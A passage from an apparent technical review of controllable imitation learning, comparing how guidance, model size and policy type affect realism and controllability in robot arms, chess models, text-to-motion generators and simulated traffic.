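The function $\phi$ turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a picture's influence fades with distance. The nearest pictures dominate each sum, so an outcome can score well by resembling just one desired picture. The gradient of $d$ replaces the classifier's gradient. Du and Song also trained the dynamics model on noisy actions, and steering became much worse without them.

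DynaGuide was tested on a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and a button. The unguided policy chose among these more or less at random. DynaGuide produced the requested behaviour in 70% of trials on average, 8.7 times as often as the unguided policy, and did better than ITPS.

A policy trained with a picture of the goal as its label was almost perfect on the same requests. But its success fell below 10% when the pictures showed the requested object in the right position and everything else, including the robot, in random positions. DynaGuide succeeded 5.4 times as often with these pictures. Ordinary conditioning was therefore better than guidance for requests like those in training, but not for unfamiliar ones.

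DynaGuide can also bring out rare behaviour, as in the three-action example. When Du and Song removed all but 1% of the demonstrations of turning on the switch, the guided policy still turned it on in 40% of trials. They compared this with a more cautious method that samples five actions from the unguided policy and executes the one with the best predicted outcome. This method did worse than guidance when the requested behaviour was rare. It can only choose actions that the policy already produces, and five samples include an action with a probability of 5% only 23% of the time.

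On a real robot arm, guidance made an existing cup-moving policy pick the cup of the requested colour in 72.5% of trials. It also doubled how often the arm touched a computer mouse, which the policy had never been trained to handle, although the arm still touched the cups more often.

As the guidance strength increased, the robot turned on the switch more often at first, then less often as its movements became unstable. The best values were usually between 1.2 and 1.8. They can't be compared with $w$ in the other studies because their scale depends on the units of $d$. Du and Song did not compare successful rollouts with the demonstrations, so a guided robot might turn on the switch in a way that no demonstrator would.

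### Guidance taken directly from demonstrations

Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, compute the label's influence without training another network. For a finite set of recordings, the direction that removes noise is given exactly by a weighted average of the recorded actions minus the current noisy action. Recorded actions get more weight if they resemble the noisy action and come from a similar state. The method computes this direction once from the recordings with the label and once from all recordings, then adds $w$ times the difference to the trained policy's estimate of the direction.

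In one test, the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and its score is the share of the target that the block covers. The request was to move clockwise around the head of the block. The original policy scored 0.90 but did not meet the request. The guided policy met it and scored only slightly lower, at 0.88. A policy computed only from the recordings with the label also met the request but scored 0.79.

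The last comparison doesn't show that guidance is better than training on matching recordings alone. Policies computed directly from recordings scored only 0.80 on this task even with all the data, so most of the gap comes from the type of policy. A fairer baseline would be a neural network trained on the matching recordings. Mishra and Manchester also report only whether each policy met the request, not the share of rollouts in which it did, so the gain in control is unmeasured.

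### Safer traffic with less realistic driving

Developers of self-driving cars need realistic, controllable simulated traffic. Xiao, Erden and Wang (2025), in *Controllable Latent Diffusion for Traffic Simulation*, measured both properties with and without a push. Control here means avoiding collisions and staying on the road, not following a behaviour label.

The model compresses driving paths into short vectors and learns to generate such vectors by diffusion. Reinforcement learning applies the push during training by adjusting the model's parameters to raise the average reward of the paths it generates. A path gets a reward of −1 if the car hits something or leaves the road, and 0 otherwise.

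The researchers measured realism by comparing the forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) of simulated and recorded cars. For each quantity, they computed the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average shift that would make the simulated values match the recorded distribution. The realism score is the mean of the three distances, so lower is better.

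| Model | Realism distance | Collision failures | Off-road failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reward guidance | 0.655 | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| Without reward guidance | 0.350 | 0.483 | 0.450 |

The reward cut collision failures by about half and off-road failures by 70%, but the realism distance rose by 87%. Xiao and colleagues present this as a balanced trade-off between realism and control.

The two aims don't conflict in the data, however, because recorded drivers seldom crash or leave the road. A perfect imitator would therefore do well on all three measures. The model without the reward fails in almost half of the scenarios, which shows that it is a poor imitator despite its better realism score. That score covers only how cars speed up, slow down and turn, not where they are in relation to the road and other cars. The published objective for the reward stage has no term that keeps the model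 close to the recorded driving, so nothing in it discourages unnatural acceleration as long as the car stays safe. A penalty for departing from the original model, like the one in Allie's chess search, might have preserved more realism.

Xiao and colleagues also list results for CTG, an earlier traffic model that applies guidance while it generates paths. Guidance against collisions lowered its failure rate from 0.301 to 0.271 but raised its realism distance from 0.396 to 0.596. Guidance against leaving the road raised both the distance, to 0.501, and the failure rate, to 0.455. These figures come from CTG's own paper, which may count failures differently, but they suggest that guidance can worsen realism without making the traffic safer.

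### Limiting the damage

One reply to overly strong guidance is to rescale the result. Kang and colleagues keep the direction of the guided velocity $v_{\text{guided}}$ but give it the length of the ordinary conditional velocity $v_{\text{cond}}$:

$$v_{\text{rescaled}}=v_{\text{guided}}\,\frac{\lVert v_{\text{cond}}\rVert}{\lVert v_{\text{guided}}\rVert}$$

Suppose the prediction without an instruction is $(3,0)$ and the one with it is $(3,4)$, which has length 5. Guidance with $w=3$ gives $(3,12)$, which is more than twice as long. Rescaling this to length 5 gives about $(1.2,\ 4.9)$. The result is still much steeper than the conditional prediction, and the movement to the right, which was 3 in both predictions, has shrunk to 1.2. Rescaling therefore prevents excessively large corrections but not corrections in an unusual direction.

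DynaGuide adopts a remedy from ITPS, repeating each noise-removal step, usually four times. The repetitions let the policy move the action back towards the behaviour it was trained on before the noise level falls. Du and Song found that more repetitions generally improved steering at high strength but required more computation.

The program can also apply guidance only during the first, noisiest steps and let the ordinary policy finish the action. Du and Song saw why this might work in a simple simulation where an agent had to touch a square of a given colour. During the early steps, the policy pulled the action towards the nearest square while guidance pulled it towards the requested one. Later, both pulled in the same direction. Once the early steps have settled which square the agent will approach, further guidance can do little except distort the action. If guidance stops too soon, though,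 the policy may return to the nearest square.

Early stopping and rescaling can make the chosen movement more natural, but they don't make the policy choose each action as often as the demonstrators did. In the three-action example, a policy that took the rare action smoothly would still take it far too often. Early stopping is also impossible with CAG, which combines the actions only after denoising ends.

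## Does a larger model ease the trade-off?

A larger model sometimes eases the trade-off. Among models that turn a written description into human motion, larger versions both followed the text better and produced more realistic motion. For policies that act step by step, such as chess models and robot arms, there appears to be no experiment that varies only the model's size and measures both imitation and control. Larger policies usually predict recorded actions better, but in theory their controllability could either improve or worsen.

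### Why theory does not settle the direction

A model's *capacity* is how complex a function it can represent, and researchers usually measure it by the number of parameters. A model with too little capacity has to leave something out, and training on the imitation loss favours the omissions that raise the loss least.

In the example of a path with one fork, ignoring the label adds 0.69 nats per path to the loss, while spreading the velocities 30% too widely adds 2.8. A larger network can learn both to follow the label and to match the spread. A small network that can learn only one gets the lower loss by learning the spread, and its rollouts then take the requested branch half the time.

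This argument assumes that using the label takes about as much capacity as getting the movement right. It may take far less, because a label with two values is a simple input. In that case, even a small network would learn to use the label.

Extra capacity can also make the label less useful. Let $\varphi(s)$ be the features that a network extracts from the state. Throwing away detail can never make the label easier to guess, so

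$$H(y\mid \varphi(s))\ \ge\ H(y\mid s)$$

Suppose a robot learns to make tea and coffee in two kitchens that differ only in their tiles. In one kitchen, 99% of the demonstrations show tea, and in the other, 99% show coffee. At the start of an episode, the instruction gives a small network that can't tell the kitchens apart up to 0.69 nats of information about which drink to make. It gives a larger network that recognises the tiles at most 0.056 nats. The larger network may therefore learn to make tea whenever it sees the first kitchen's tiles, whatever the user requests.

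A perfect imitator would learn from the remaining 1% of demonstrations to follow the instruction in both kitchens, so a network with enough capacity and data could still become fully controllable. If every demonstration in the first kitchen had been of tea, the loss would not reward responding to "coffee" there, and more capacity would not change that.

The large robot policies that ignore instructions seem to have the second problem. π0.5 has 3.35 billion parameters, yet it usually carried out the familiar task when the instruction named a different object. Jiang and colleagues found that changing the instruction changed the action predictions in the intermediate layers of such policies, but the instruction's words contributed only weakly to the final action. The networks could evidently represent the instruction, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain why they ignored it.

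Larger models also appear to rely less on shortcuts. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained policies with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on more than 8,300 hours of people playing 3D video games. A policy that receives its own past actions can predict the next one quite well by repeating the last one, without using the screen. With more parameters and more training, the policies responded more to what caused the players' actions.

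That shortcut fails whenever a player changes what they are doing, so the recordings contain many counterexamples, whereas a scene that always comes with the same instruction provides none. Yue and colleagues also gave the policies no written instructions when testing game scores and causality, so those results don't measure control. The scores improved only modestly with size. The largest policy finished a hovercraft lap in 36.8 seconds on average and the smallest in 41.1, while their scores in a shooting game were too close to tell apart.

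### Models that turn text into motion

The best evidence on both measures comes from models that generate a whole human movement from a written description. The description serves as a behaviour label, and researchers can score how realistic the movement is and how well it matches the description. However, these models don't act in an environment, so small errors can't lead them into unfamiliar states.

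*Kimodo* (2026) describes a diffusion model trained on 700 hours of motion capture with human-written descriptions. The test descriptions cover only types of action absent from training. To measure control, an evaluation network compares each generated motion with all the test descriptions, and the motion counts as a match if the description it was generated from is among the three closest. The distance between the distributions of generated and recorded motions, as represented by the same network, measures realism, and a smaller distance means more realistic motion.

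| Parameters | Matches, general descriptions | Matches, detailed descriptions | Distance, general descriptions | Foot sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 64.0% | 55.5% | 3.10 | 4.53 cm/s |
| 148 million | 69.2% | 60.1% | 2.36 | 4.45 cm/s |
| 282 million | 71.9% | 63.5% | 1.85 | 3.87 cm/s |
| Recorded motion | 75.6% | 79.4% | 0 | 2.21 cm/s |

Every measure improved with model size. The largest model kept closest to positions the user had fixed in advance, with an average whole-body error of 2.67 cm, compared with 3.56 cm for the smallest.

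The same evaluation network produces both main measures, so they are not independent. The distance also doesn't capture some visible faults. A version of the large model that predicted the path and the body movement together had a better distance, 1.65, but its feet slid almost twice as fast. Foot sliding doesn't depend on the evaluation network's features, so the fact that it declines with model size is separate evidence of better realism.

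The model also uses a text guidance strength of 2 by default. A fuller comparison would vary this strength at each model size, since a small model might match a large one on control if the user raised it and accepted less realistic motion.

In *HY-Motion 1.0*, Wen, Shuai and colleagues (2025) built flow-matching models in three sizes and trained the middle one in two ways. They asked people to rate motions from 1 to 5.

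| Parameters | Pretraining data | Instruction following | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 billion | 3,000 hours | 3.10 | 2.91 |
| 0.46 billion | 3,000 hours | 3.20 | 3.26 |
| 1 billion | 3,000 hours | 3.34 | 3.34 |
| 0.46 billion | None, only 400 curated hours | 3.05 | 3.31 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that instruction following keeps improving with size while quality levels off after 0.46 billion parameters, but the differences are small. In a separate comparison with four other text-to-motion models, the final 1-billion-parameter model scored 3.24 for instruction following and 3.43 for quality, so a gap of 0.1 can come from the raters or from a different stage of training. If quality does level off first, that would fit the idea that a small network learns to move well and only a larger one learns to follow the details of the label, but Kimodo's results don't show the same order.

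Two other studies found that both measures improve with size. *Go to Zero* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports gradual gains in realism and text matching, although models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters scored almost the same on its metrics. *Unveiling the Impact of Data and Model Scaling on High-Level Control* (2025) reports steady gains on both for a system that generates humanoid robot motions from a fixed vocabulary of short movements. Its smallest generators sometimes did better with 256 movements than with 65,536, probably because the coarser vocabulary left them less detail to learn.

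In the text-only tests, these models had no scene from which to guess the request, so the description was almost the only information about which motion to produce. Using it lowers the loss a great deal, so better imitation and better control go together in these tests. The results support the first half of the capacity argument, but they can't show what happens when the scene, such as a kitchen or a game position, already suggests what to do.

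### Chess models

Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 at three main sizes, on the same games and for the same number of steps. It matched 55.4% of human moves with 5 million parameters, 56.6% with 23 million and 57.1% with 79 million. The smallest version has a simplified component that lowers its accuracy by about 0.2 points, so size accounts for roughly 1.5 points of the 1.7-point gain. Monroe and colleagues did not report skill calibration at any size.

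Increasing model size improved predictions of strong players' moves several times more than predictions of weak players' moves. Allie's plain policy also fell furthest short of the requested rating against strong opponents, so a larger model might well be better calibrated there. Accuracy can't confirm this, because search greatly improved Allie's calibration while hardly changing its accuracy.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* also tested model size. Its main model, Allie, has 355 million parameters. A version with 124 million matched human moves 1.2 percentage points less often, and one with 774 million matched them 0.3 points more often. Only the 355-million version played the games against people that were used to measure calibration. Neither chess project therefore shows whether a larger network plays closer to its rating label.

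Chess models can also infer a player's strength from the game itself. In the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, adding the seven previous positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, almost as much as a sixteen-fold increase in parameters did. The gain was greatest at low ratings, and Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier moves reveal something about the player. But when the model plays, half of those earlier moves are its own. A few poor ones could make the player seem weaker than the label specifies, and a larger network might detect this apparent weakness more easily.

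One player rated 1640 wrote that Allie, which also receives the game history, played worse when it was losing, as a human would. This may be faithful imitation, but it may also make the playing strength harder to set. A useful test would keep the label fixed, vary the quality of the earlier moves, and compare the effect across model sizes.

### Robot policies

In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) found that simple two-layer networks conditioned on a goal or a reward could compete with much more complicated methods. Success depended on choosing the network's capacity carefully, either through its architecture or through regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. They measured task performance, so the result doesn't show how capacity changes the balance between imitation and control.

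The most thorough size comparison for a robot policy is in *WorldToken* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It covers 50 policies, with five sizes from 44 million to 1.49 billion parameters, five amounts of training data and two training runs of each combination. The comparison uses about 350,000 test episodes across 23 simulated kitchen tasks. The table shows what changed between the policies with 44 million and 219 million parameters, averaged over the two runs. Imitation error is the typical difference between the policy's actions and those in held-out demonstrations.

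| Demonstrations per task | Reduction in imitation error | Increase in task success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 6 points |
| 100 | 6% | 6 points |
| 300 | 13% | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 22% | 9 points |
| 2,900 | 23% | 6 points |

With more data, the larger policy's advantage in imitation grew more than fourfold, but its advantage in success hardly changed. Above 219 million parameters, imitation error no longer fell consistently. With 300 demonstrations per task, the largest policy imitated worse than the 85-million-parameter one but succeeded slightly more often, in about 50% of episodes against 47%. Yang and colleagues suspect the data are too repetitive, because the benchmark's software produces them by transforming a fixed set of human demonstrations.

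The policies receive the task as an input, but their success rates don't measure how well that input controls them. To measure control, the researchers would have to request different tasks in an unchanged kitchen. On a related set of RoboCasa tasks, Lian and colleagues found that a policy without instructions did nearly as well as one with them, so a larger network could raise its success rate there just by recognising scenes better.

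The same experiments do show that larger policies depended more on history. When trained policies could use only the current observation instead of the last ten, success fell by an average of 11 points for the smallest size and 16 to 17 points for the three largest. Larger networks may simply make better use of recent movement. Their greater dependence on history also gives them more opportunity to infer the task from what the robot has been doing, which would matter if a user changed the instruction halfway through.

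Another study explains why imitation alone may need so much capacity. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) wrote programs that move a simulated robot arm in a human-like way, with smooth paths, varied grasps and speeds, and occasional mistakes. Policies trained on these demonstrations kept improving as their size increased to about 500 million parameters, even though each policy learned only one task and received exact object positions instead of images. Policies for older simulated benchmarks typically have about 0.5 million parameters.

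These policies had no behaviour label, so the result is not direct evidence about control, but it does make the first half of the capacity argument more plausible. If human-like movement alone can occupy hundreds of millions of parameters, a smaller network can still lower its loss a lot by imitating movement more precisely, and a label that lowers the loss by a fraction of a nat has to compete with that for capacity.

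Park and Levine also found that giving a policy the recent history lowered its training loss and action error but reduced its success, even with a continuous supply of new demonstrations. In *ISS Policy*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that success rose on all four tasks they tested as their diffusion network grew from 45 to 215 million parameters. They did not measure whether the policy could follow different requests in the same situation.

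### Size, data, training time and pretraining

Larger models are often also trained on more data, for longer or from a different starting point, and each of these can change controllability on its own. In *HY-Motion 1.0*, the mid-sized model followed instructions better after pretraining on 3,000 hours of motion than after training on the curated 400 hours alone (3.20 against 3.05). Its motion quality was about the same, and the gain in instruction following was as large as the gain from doubling the parameters.

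The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Kimodo removed 90% of the recordings but kept some of every type of action. Text matching barely changed, falling from 71.5% to 71.0%, but the average error on fixed body positions rose from 2.77 to 4.60 cm. Fewer repetitions of each action therefore made spatial control less precise. For the kitchen policies, going from 50 to 2,900 demonstrations per task raised success by 33 to 39 points, far more than any increase in model size did.

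Training time had less consistent effects. Halving Allie's training steps hardly changed its accuracy, but halving its data lowered it by a full point. In Kimodo, using four times as many examples in each training update, without changing the model's size, raised text matching from 69.4% to 73.6% and also improved realism. In Zhan and colleagues' Cheetah experiments, by contrast, longer training clearly improved imitation but not control.

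Pretraining makes comparisons between robot policies especially hard to interpret. A WorldToken policy with 85 million parameters, trained from scratch except for its text encoder, succeeded in 59.5% of the kitchen episodes. That is close to the 62.1% reported for the pretrained π0.5, which has about 40 times as many parameters. Architecture matters too, since Maia-3 predicts human moves better than Allie does, with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters.

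Park and Levine's simulator would allow a much cleaner experiment. Its programs can vary the speed of a movement, so researchers could give that speed to the policy as a label and train networks of 0.5 million to 500 million parameters on unlimited demonstrations. They could then measure imitation on new demonstrations and check whether each rollout has the requested speed. To test both halves of the capacity argument, they could run the experiment twice, once with every speed in every starting position and once with each starting position tied to a single speed.

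## Does the type of policy matter?

In the few experiments that compare types of policy, no type is consistently easier to control. A recurrent network and a variational autoencoder trained on the same basketball paths matched the requested destination about equally often (80% and 82%). A change to the training loss improved both by much more than the gap between them. In a 2026 comparison of an autoregressive and a diffusion model of traffic, which model does better depends on how the gain is measured. How the label enters the network seems to matter at least as much as the type of network.

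### Where the label enters

| Type of policy | Usual place of the label | Failure this invites |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | An extra input at every step | The network predicts from recent motion and gives the label little weight |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | An input to the decoder, beside the latent variable $z$ | $z$ also encodes the label, and the decoder follows $z$ |
| Autoregressive transformer | One token among many | Most of the attention goes to other tokens |
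| Diffusion or flow policy | An input while removing noise, often strengthened by guidance | Strong guidance produces actions that are rare in the demonstrations |

Many recurrent policies also lose fidelity because they output a single bell curve for each number in the action. Suppose that half the players who end near the basket pass a defender by moving 1 foot to the left, and the other half by moving 1 foot to the right. The bell curve with the lowest loss is centred at zero with a standard deviation of 1 foot, so the policy's most likely move is straight at the defender, which no player did. The label "near the basket" doesn't prevent this because it covers both moves, but the label "left" would. The other three types of policy can represent both options. A latent variable can determine which side the decoder picks, a transformer can assign a probability to each side, and a diffusion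 policy can turn some samples of random noise into a left move and others into a right one.

The places in the table are common but optional. RADT, for example, is a transformer that uses the requested return to rescale its internal features. A fair comparison of policy types therefore requires feeding in the label the same way for each type.

### Codes instead of labels

Researchers found early on that policies trained by adversarial imitation can ignore an input. This method doesn't use the usual imitation loss. Instead, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish recorded state-action pairs from the policy's own, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as recorded.

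Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, gave such a policy a random code $c$, hoping that each code would come to stand for one kind of behaviour. The discriminator never sees the code, so a policy can fool it just as well while ignoring $c$. InfoGAIL therefore adds a reward when a third network, $Q$, can guess the code from the rollout $\tau$. This raises a lower bound on the information that the rollout holds about the code:

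$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(c\mid\tau)\right]+H(c)\ \le\ I(c;\tau)$$

In one test, 80 recorded drives in a racing simulator showed a car passing another on the left or right. Without the extra reward, the policy passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. The discriminator judged single steps, so one run could imitate parts of both manoeuvres. With the reward, the two codes produced passes on different sides, with few exceptions.

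$Q$ also assigned 81.9% of the recorded steps to the correct side, compared with 90.8% for a network trained on the true labels. This accuracy measures how well $Q$ sorts demonstrations, not how often a rollout passes on the intended side. A user also can't request "left" until someone has watched the rollouts to find out which code produces it. Zhan and colleagues' mutual-information baseline applied the same idea to known labels and improved control only slightly.

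In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) used an encoder to turn each demonstration into a code, and gave that code to the discriminator as well as the policy. The discriminator checks whether the policy's behaviour fits the code, so the policy can no longer succeed by ignoring it. They combined this adversarial training with an autoencoder because autoencoder policies covered the full range of demonstrated behaviour but failed after small errors, while adversarial policies were more robust but reproduced only some of the behaviours. With a simulated two-legged walker, the adversarial stage brought the policy's speed closer to that of the demonstration it was copying. Fidelity and control improved together, probably because a walker that stumbles can't hold a given speed.

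A later comparison was less favourable to both adversarial methods. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (Vahabpour and colleagues, 2022) used behavioural cloning to train policies conditioned on a code. For each demonstration, the method tries many codes and trains on the one that best predicts the recorded actions. On a simulated Cheetah running at different speeds, the mutual information between code and speed was 1.58 for this method, 0.75 for Wang and colleagues' method and 0.15 for InfoGAIL. If these figures are in nats, they correspond to distinguishing about five, two and one equally common speeds, respectively.

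The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the one for Wang and colleagues' method uses the speed of the encoded demonstration instead of the code. Tuning may also have affected the results. InfoGAIL scored 766 on a circle-drawing task where the demonstrator scored 998, although Li and colleagues had shown that it could separate and imitate all three kinds of circle on that task.

### A recurrent network with and without a latent variable

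Zhan and colleagues compared two types of policy using the same labels, each of which was one of three ranges for a basketball player's final distance from the basket. They trained each type with and without the style-consistency loss, using five seeds for each combination.

| Policy | Style-consistency, five seeds | Negative log-density per step |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 79, 79, 80, 81, 81% | −7.7 |
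| Recurrent network with style-consistency loss | 81, 86, 91, 95, 98% | −7.6 |
| Autoencoder | 81, 82, 82, 82, 82% | −8.0 |
| Autoencoder with style-consistency loss | 91, 92, 97, 98, 98% | −7.8 |

The extra loss raised the median from 80% to 91% for the recurrent network and from 82% to 97% for the autoencoder. Both became slightly worse at imitation. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder is generally better at both imitation and control.

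Without the extra loss, the autoencoder is slightly but consistently more controllable than the recurrent network, since its worst seed equals the recurrent network's best. With the extra loss, the lead grows to six points, but the two types' scores overlap and the best seed of each reaches 98%. Five seeds are too few to rule out chance.

The imitation losses are not directly comparable. The recurrent network predicts each action from the label and what has happened so far. The autoencoder also uses $z$, which comes from an encoder that has read the whole recorded path, including the steps the decoder is about to predict. The divergence term in the training loss accounts for that extra information, but the published figure omits it. Adding it would give an upper bound on the autoencoder's actual negative log-density, the quantity reported for the recurrent network.

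Zhan and colleagues don't report this term for the destination policies, but we can roughly estimate it from their main basketball comparison, where it was 2.51 nats per path without the style-consistency loss and 2.27 with it. Over 24 steps, either figure adds about 0.1 per step, which brings the autoencoder's losses to about −7.9 without the extra loss and −7.7 with it. Its lead over the recurrent network shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 in the first case and from 0.2 to 0.1 in the second. The autoencoder still seems to imitate better, though a lead of 0.1 could come from rounding.

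The autoencoder's decoder for basketball is itself a recurrent network, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of adding an encoder and a latent variable. The published settings don't list a separate size for the plain recurrent network, so it is unclear whether the two policies were equally large and equally well tuned.

### One adapter for two traffic models

Direct comparisons remain rare for newer types of policy. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of playing styles in video games, still describes linking diffusion-based imitation to style labels as a promising direction. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which added the same kinds of control to two models of simulated traffic, the autoregressive SMART and the diffusion-based VBD.

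*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cuts each vehicle's path into half-second movements and replaces each one with the closest entry in a fixed vocabulary. The model predicts the next entry from the map, the vehicle's past and nearby vehicles. VBD instead generates the vehicles' future paths by removing noise, and in ECoSim it replans every 1.1 seconds.

Neither model originally took a behaviour label in these experiments. ECoSim leaves each trained model unchanged and adds small networks, called *adapters*, that feed in a request:

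1. An encoder turns the request into a vector $e$ of 256 numbers. The request can be a sketch of the path, a latent code for the behaviour or a written description.
2. Inside the traffic model, the adapter rescales and shifts the internal features $h$, giving $\gamma(e)\,h+\beta(e)$. Vehicles without a request get a vector of zeros.
3. Training begins with $\gamma$ close to 1 and $\beta$ close to 0, so the model initially drives almost as before. The adapter then learns from rollouts, which lets it practise recovering from the model's own errors.

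For the main comparison, the adapters trained on only 1% of the available scenes with matching requests, or about 5,000 scenes.

### How Waymo scores realism

The realism score comes from Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, a public competition run by the self-driving car company Waymo. A model sees about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The program turns the simulated values of a feature, such as speed, into a histogram and looks up the probability $\hat p$ of each recorded value $f_t$:

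$$m=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\hat p(f_t)\right)$$

There are nine such features. Four describe how a vehicle moves, three cover its collisions and its distance from other road users, and two describe its position relative to the road. The final score is their weighted average, and the 2023 version gave collisions and road departures double weight.

A perfect score is impossible because the histogram mixes values from different moments. Even 32 exact copies of the recording scored only 0.722 in 2023. Most of ECoSim's scores are higher, which implies that it used a later version of the measure, so its scores can be compared only with one another.

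Chen and colleagues measured control by the average distance between simulated and recorded positions. They averaged over the vehicles in each rollout and kept the best of the 32 rollouts.

| Request | VBD realism | VBD error | SMART realism | SMART error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 2.72 m | 0.773 | 1.50 m |
| Sketch | 0.743 | 0.96 m | 0.798 | 0.26 m |
| Latent code | 0.744 | 0.92 m | 0.791 | 0.32 m |
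| Text | 0.731 | 2.00 m | 0.777 | 1.35 m |

Realism and control improved with every type of request on both models. SMART had a lower error than VBD with each type, but its error was already lower without a request, and smaller even than VBD's with text. SMART's error fell by a larger percentage with a sketch (83% against 65%) and a latent code (78% against 66%), while VBD's fell by a larger percentage with text (27% against 10%). In metres, VBD's error fell more with all three.

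### Why realism and control rose together

These results don't show that a policy can be controlled without losing realism, because the measures of control and realism both improve when rollouts match the recording. The researchers derived every request from what the vehicle did next. Suppose a car turned left in the recording, and the model turns left in half its rollouts when it gets no request. When it gets a sketch of the left turn, it turns left in nearly all of them. This brings the simulated positions closer to the recorded ones and makes the recorded speeds and turns more probable, so both measures improve.

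Keeping only the best rollout also makes control look more reliable than it is. A model that turned left half the time regardless of the request would almost certainly turn left at least once in 32 rollouts, even though its style-consistency would be only 50%.

The average realism score also hides a small drop in VBD's score for interactions with other road users, which fell from 0.771 to 0.759 with a sketch and to 0.767 with text. SMART's interaction score rose slightly with every request.

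Other realism measures depend less on the particular recording. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) also pools the behaviour of all moving vehicles in a scene and compares its distribution with that of real traffic. A car could then turn right where the recorded car turned left without necessarily scoring as less realistic.

### Size, tuning and the adapter

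Size probably doesn't explain SMART's lead, since SMART has 7 million parameters and VBD has 12.3 million. Wu and colleagues also found that realism was almost the same with 7 million parameters (0.759) as with 101 million (0.761).

Differences in training are harder to rule out. SMART's adapters learned to predict the recorded movement at each step. For VBD, the program generated eight possible futures and trained on the one closest to the recording. The learning rates differed, and the adapters acted on six blocks of SMART but only two of VBD. SMART also chooses a new movement every half second, more than twice as often as VBD makes a new plan, which gives it more chances to correct an error.

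Changes to the adapter could matter as much as the choice of model. In a separate test on SMART, Chen and colleagues measured an error of 0.40 metres when they encoded the sketch again at every step and 1.06 metres when they encoded it only once. The second figure is slightly higher than VBD's error with a sketch in the main comparison. An adapter that shifted the features without rescaling them had not converged after 50,000 training steps, while the full adapter reached a lower error in under 12,000.

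The wording of the request also affected SMART's error. Automatically written descriptions of the scene reduced it by 5%, and short tags such as "turning left" by 16%.

Chen and colleagues also tried their adapter on ProSim, an earlier traffic model trained with requests from the start. With 1% of the paired data, the adapter reduced the error by 57% for sketches and 31% for text. The original ProSim, trained on all the paired data, reduced it by 59% and 13%. Changing how the request is fed into essentially the same model therefore more than doubled the error reduction for text, though part of this may come from the format of the descriptions.

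### Requests that differ from the recording

To test control when the request differs from the recording, Chen and colleagues gave 250 vehicles requests taken from other vehicles in similar situations. A car that had gone straight might now have to turn. They ran this test on SMART with adapters trained on 10% of the data.

| Request | Requested manoeuvre completed | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
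| None | – | 5.6% |
| Sketch | 70.6% | 8.4% |
| Latent code | 73.9% | 7.7% |
| Text | 69.8% | 5.2% |

Sketches and latent codes made collisions more common, even at only 50% and 70% of their normal strength, but they hardly changed how often cars left the road. Some failures came directly from following instructions, as when a car braked on request without accounting for the vehicle behind it.

In a similar test on a smaller set of scenes, following sketches raised the collision rate from 7.2% to 10.9% for SMART and from 6.5% to 10.7% for ProSim. With text, SMART's rate stayed at 7.2%, while ProSim's rose to 13.3%. Chen and colleagues did not report either test for VBD, so the comparison between autoregressive and diffusion models covers only requests that match what the vehicles actually did.
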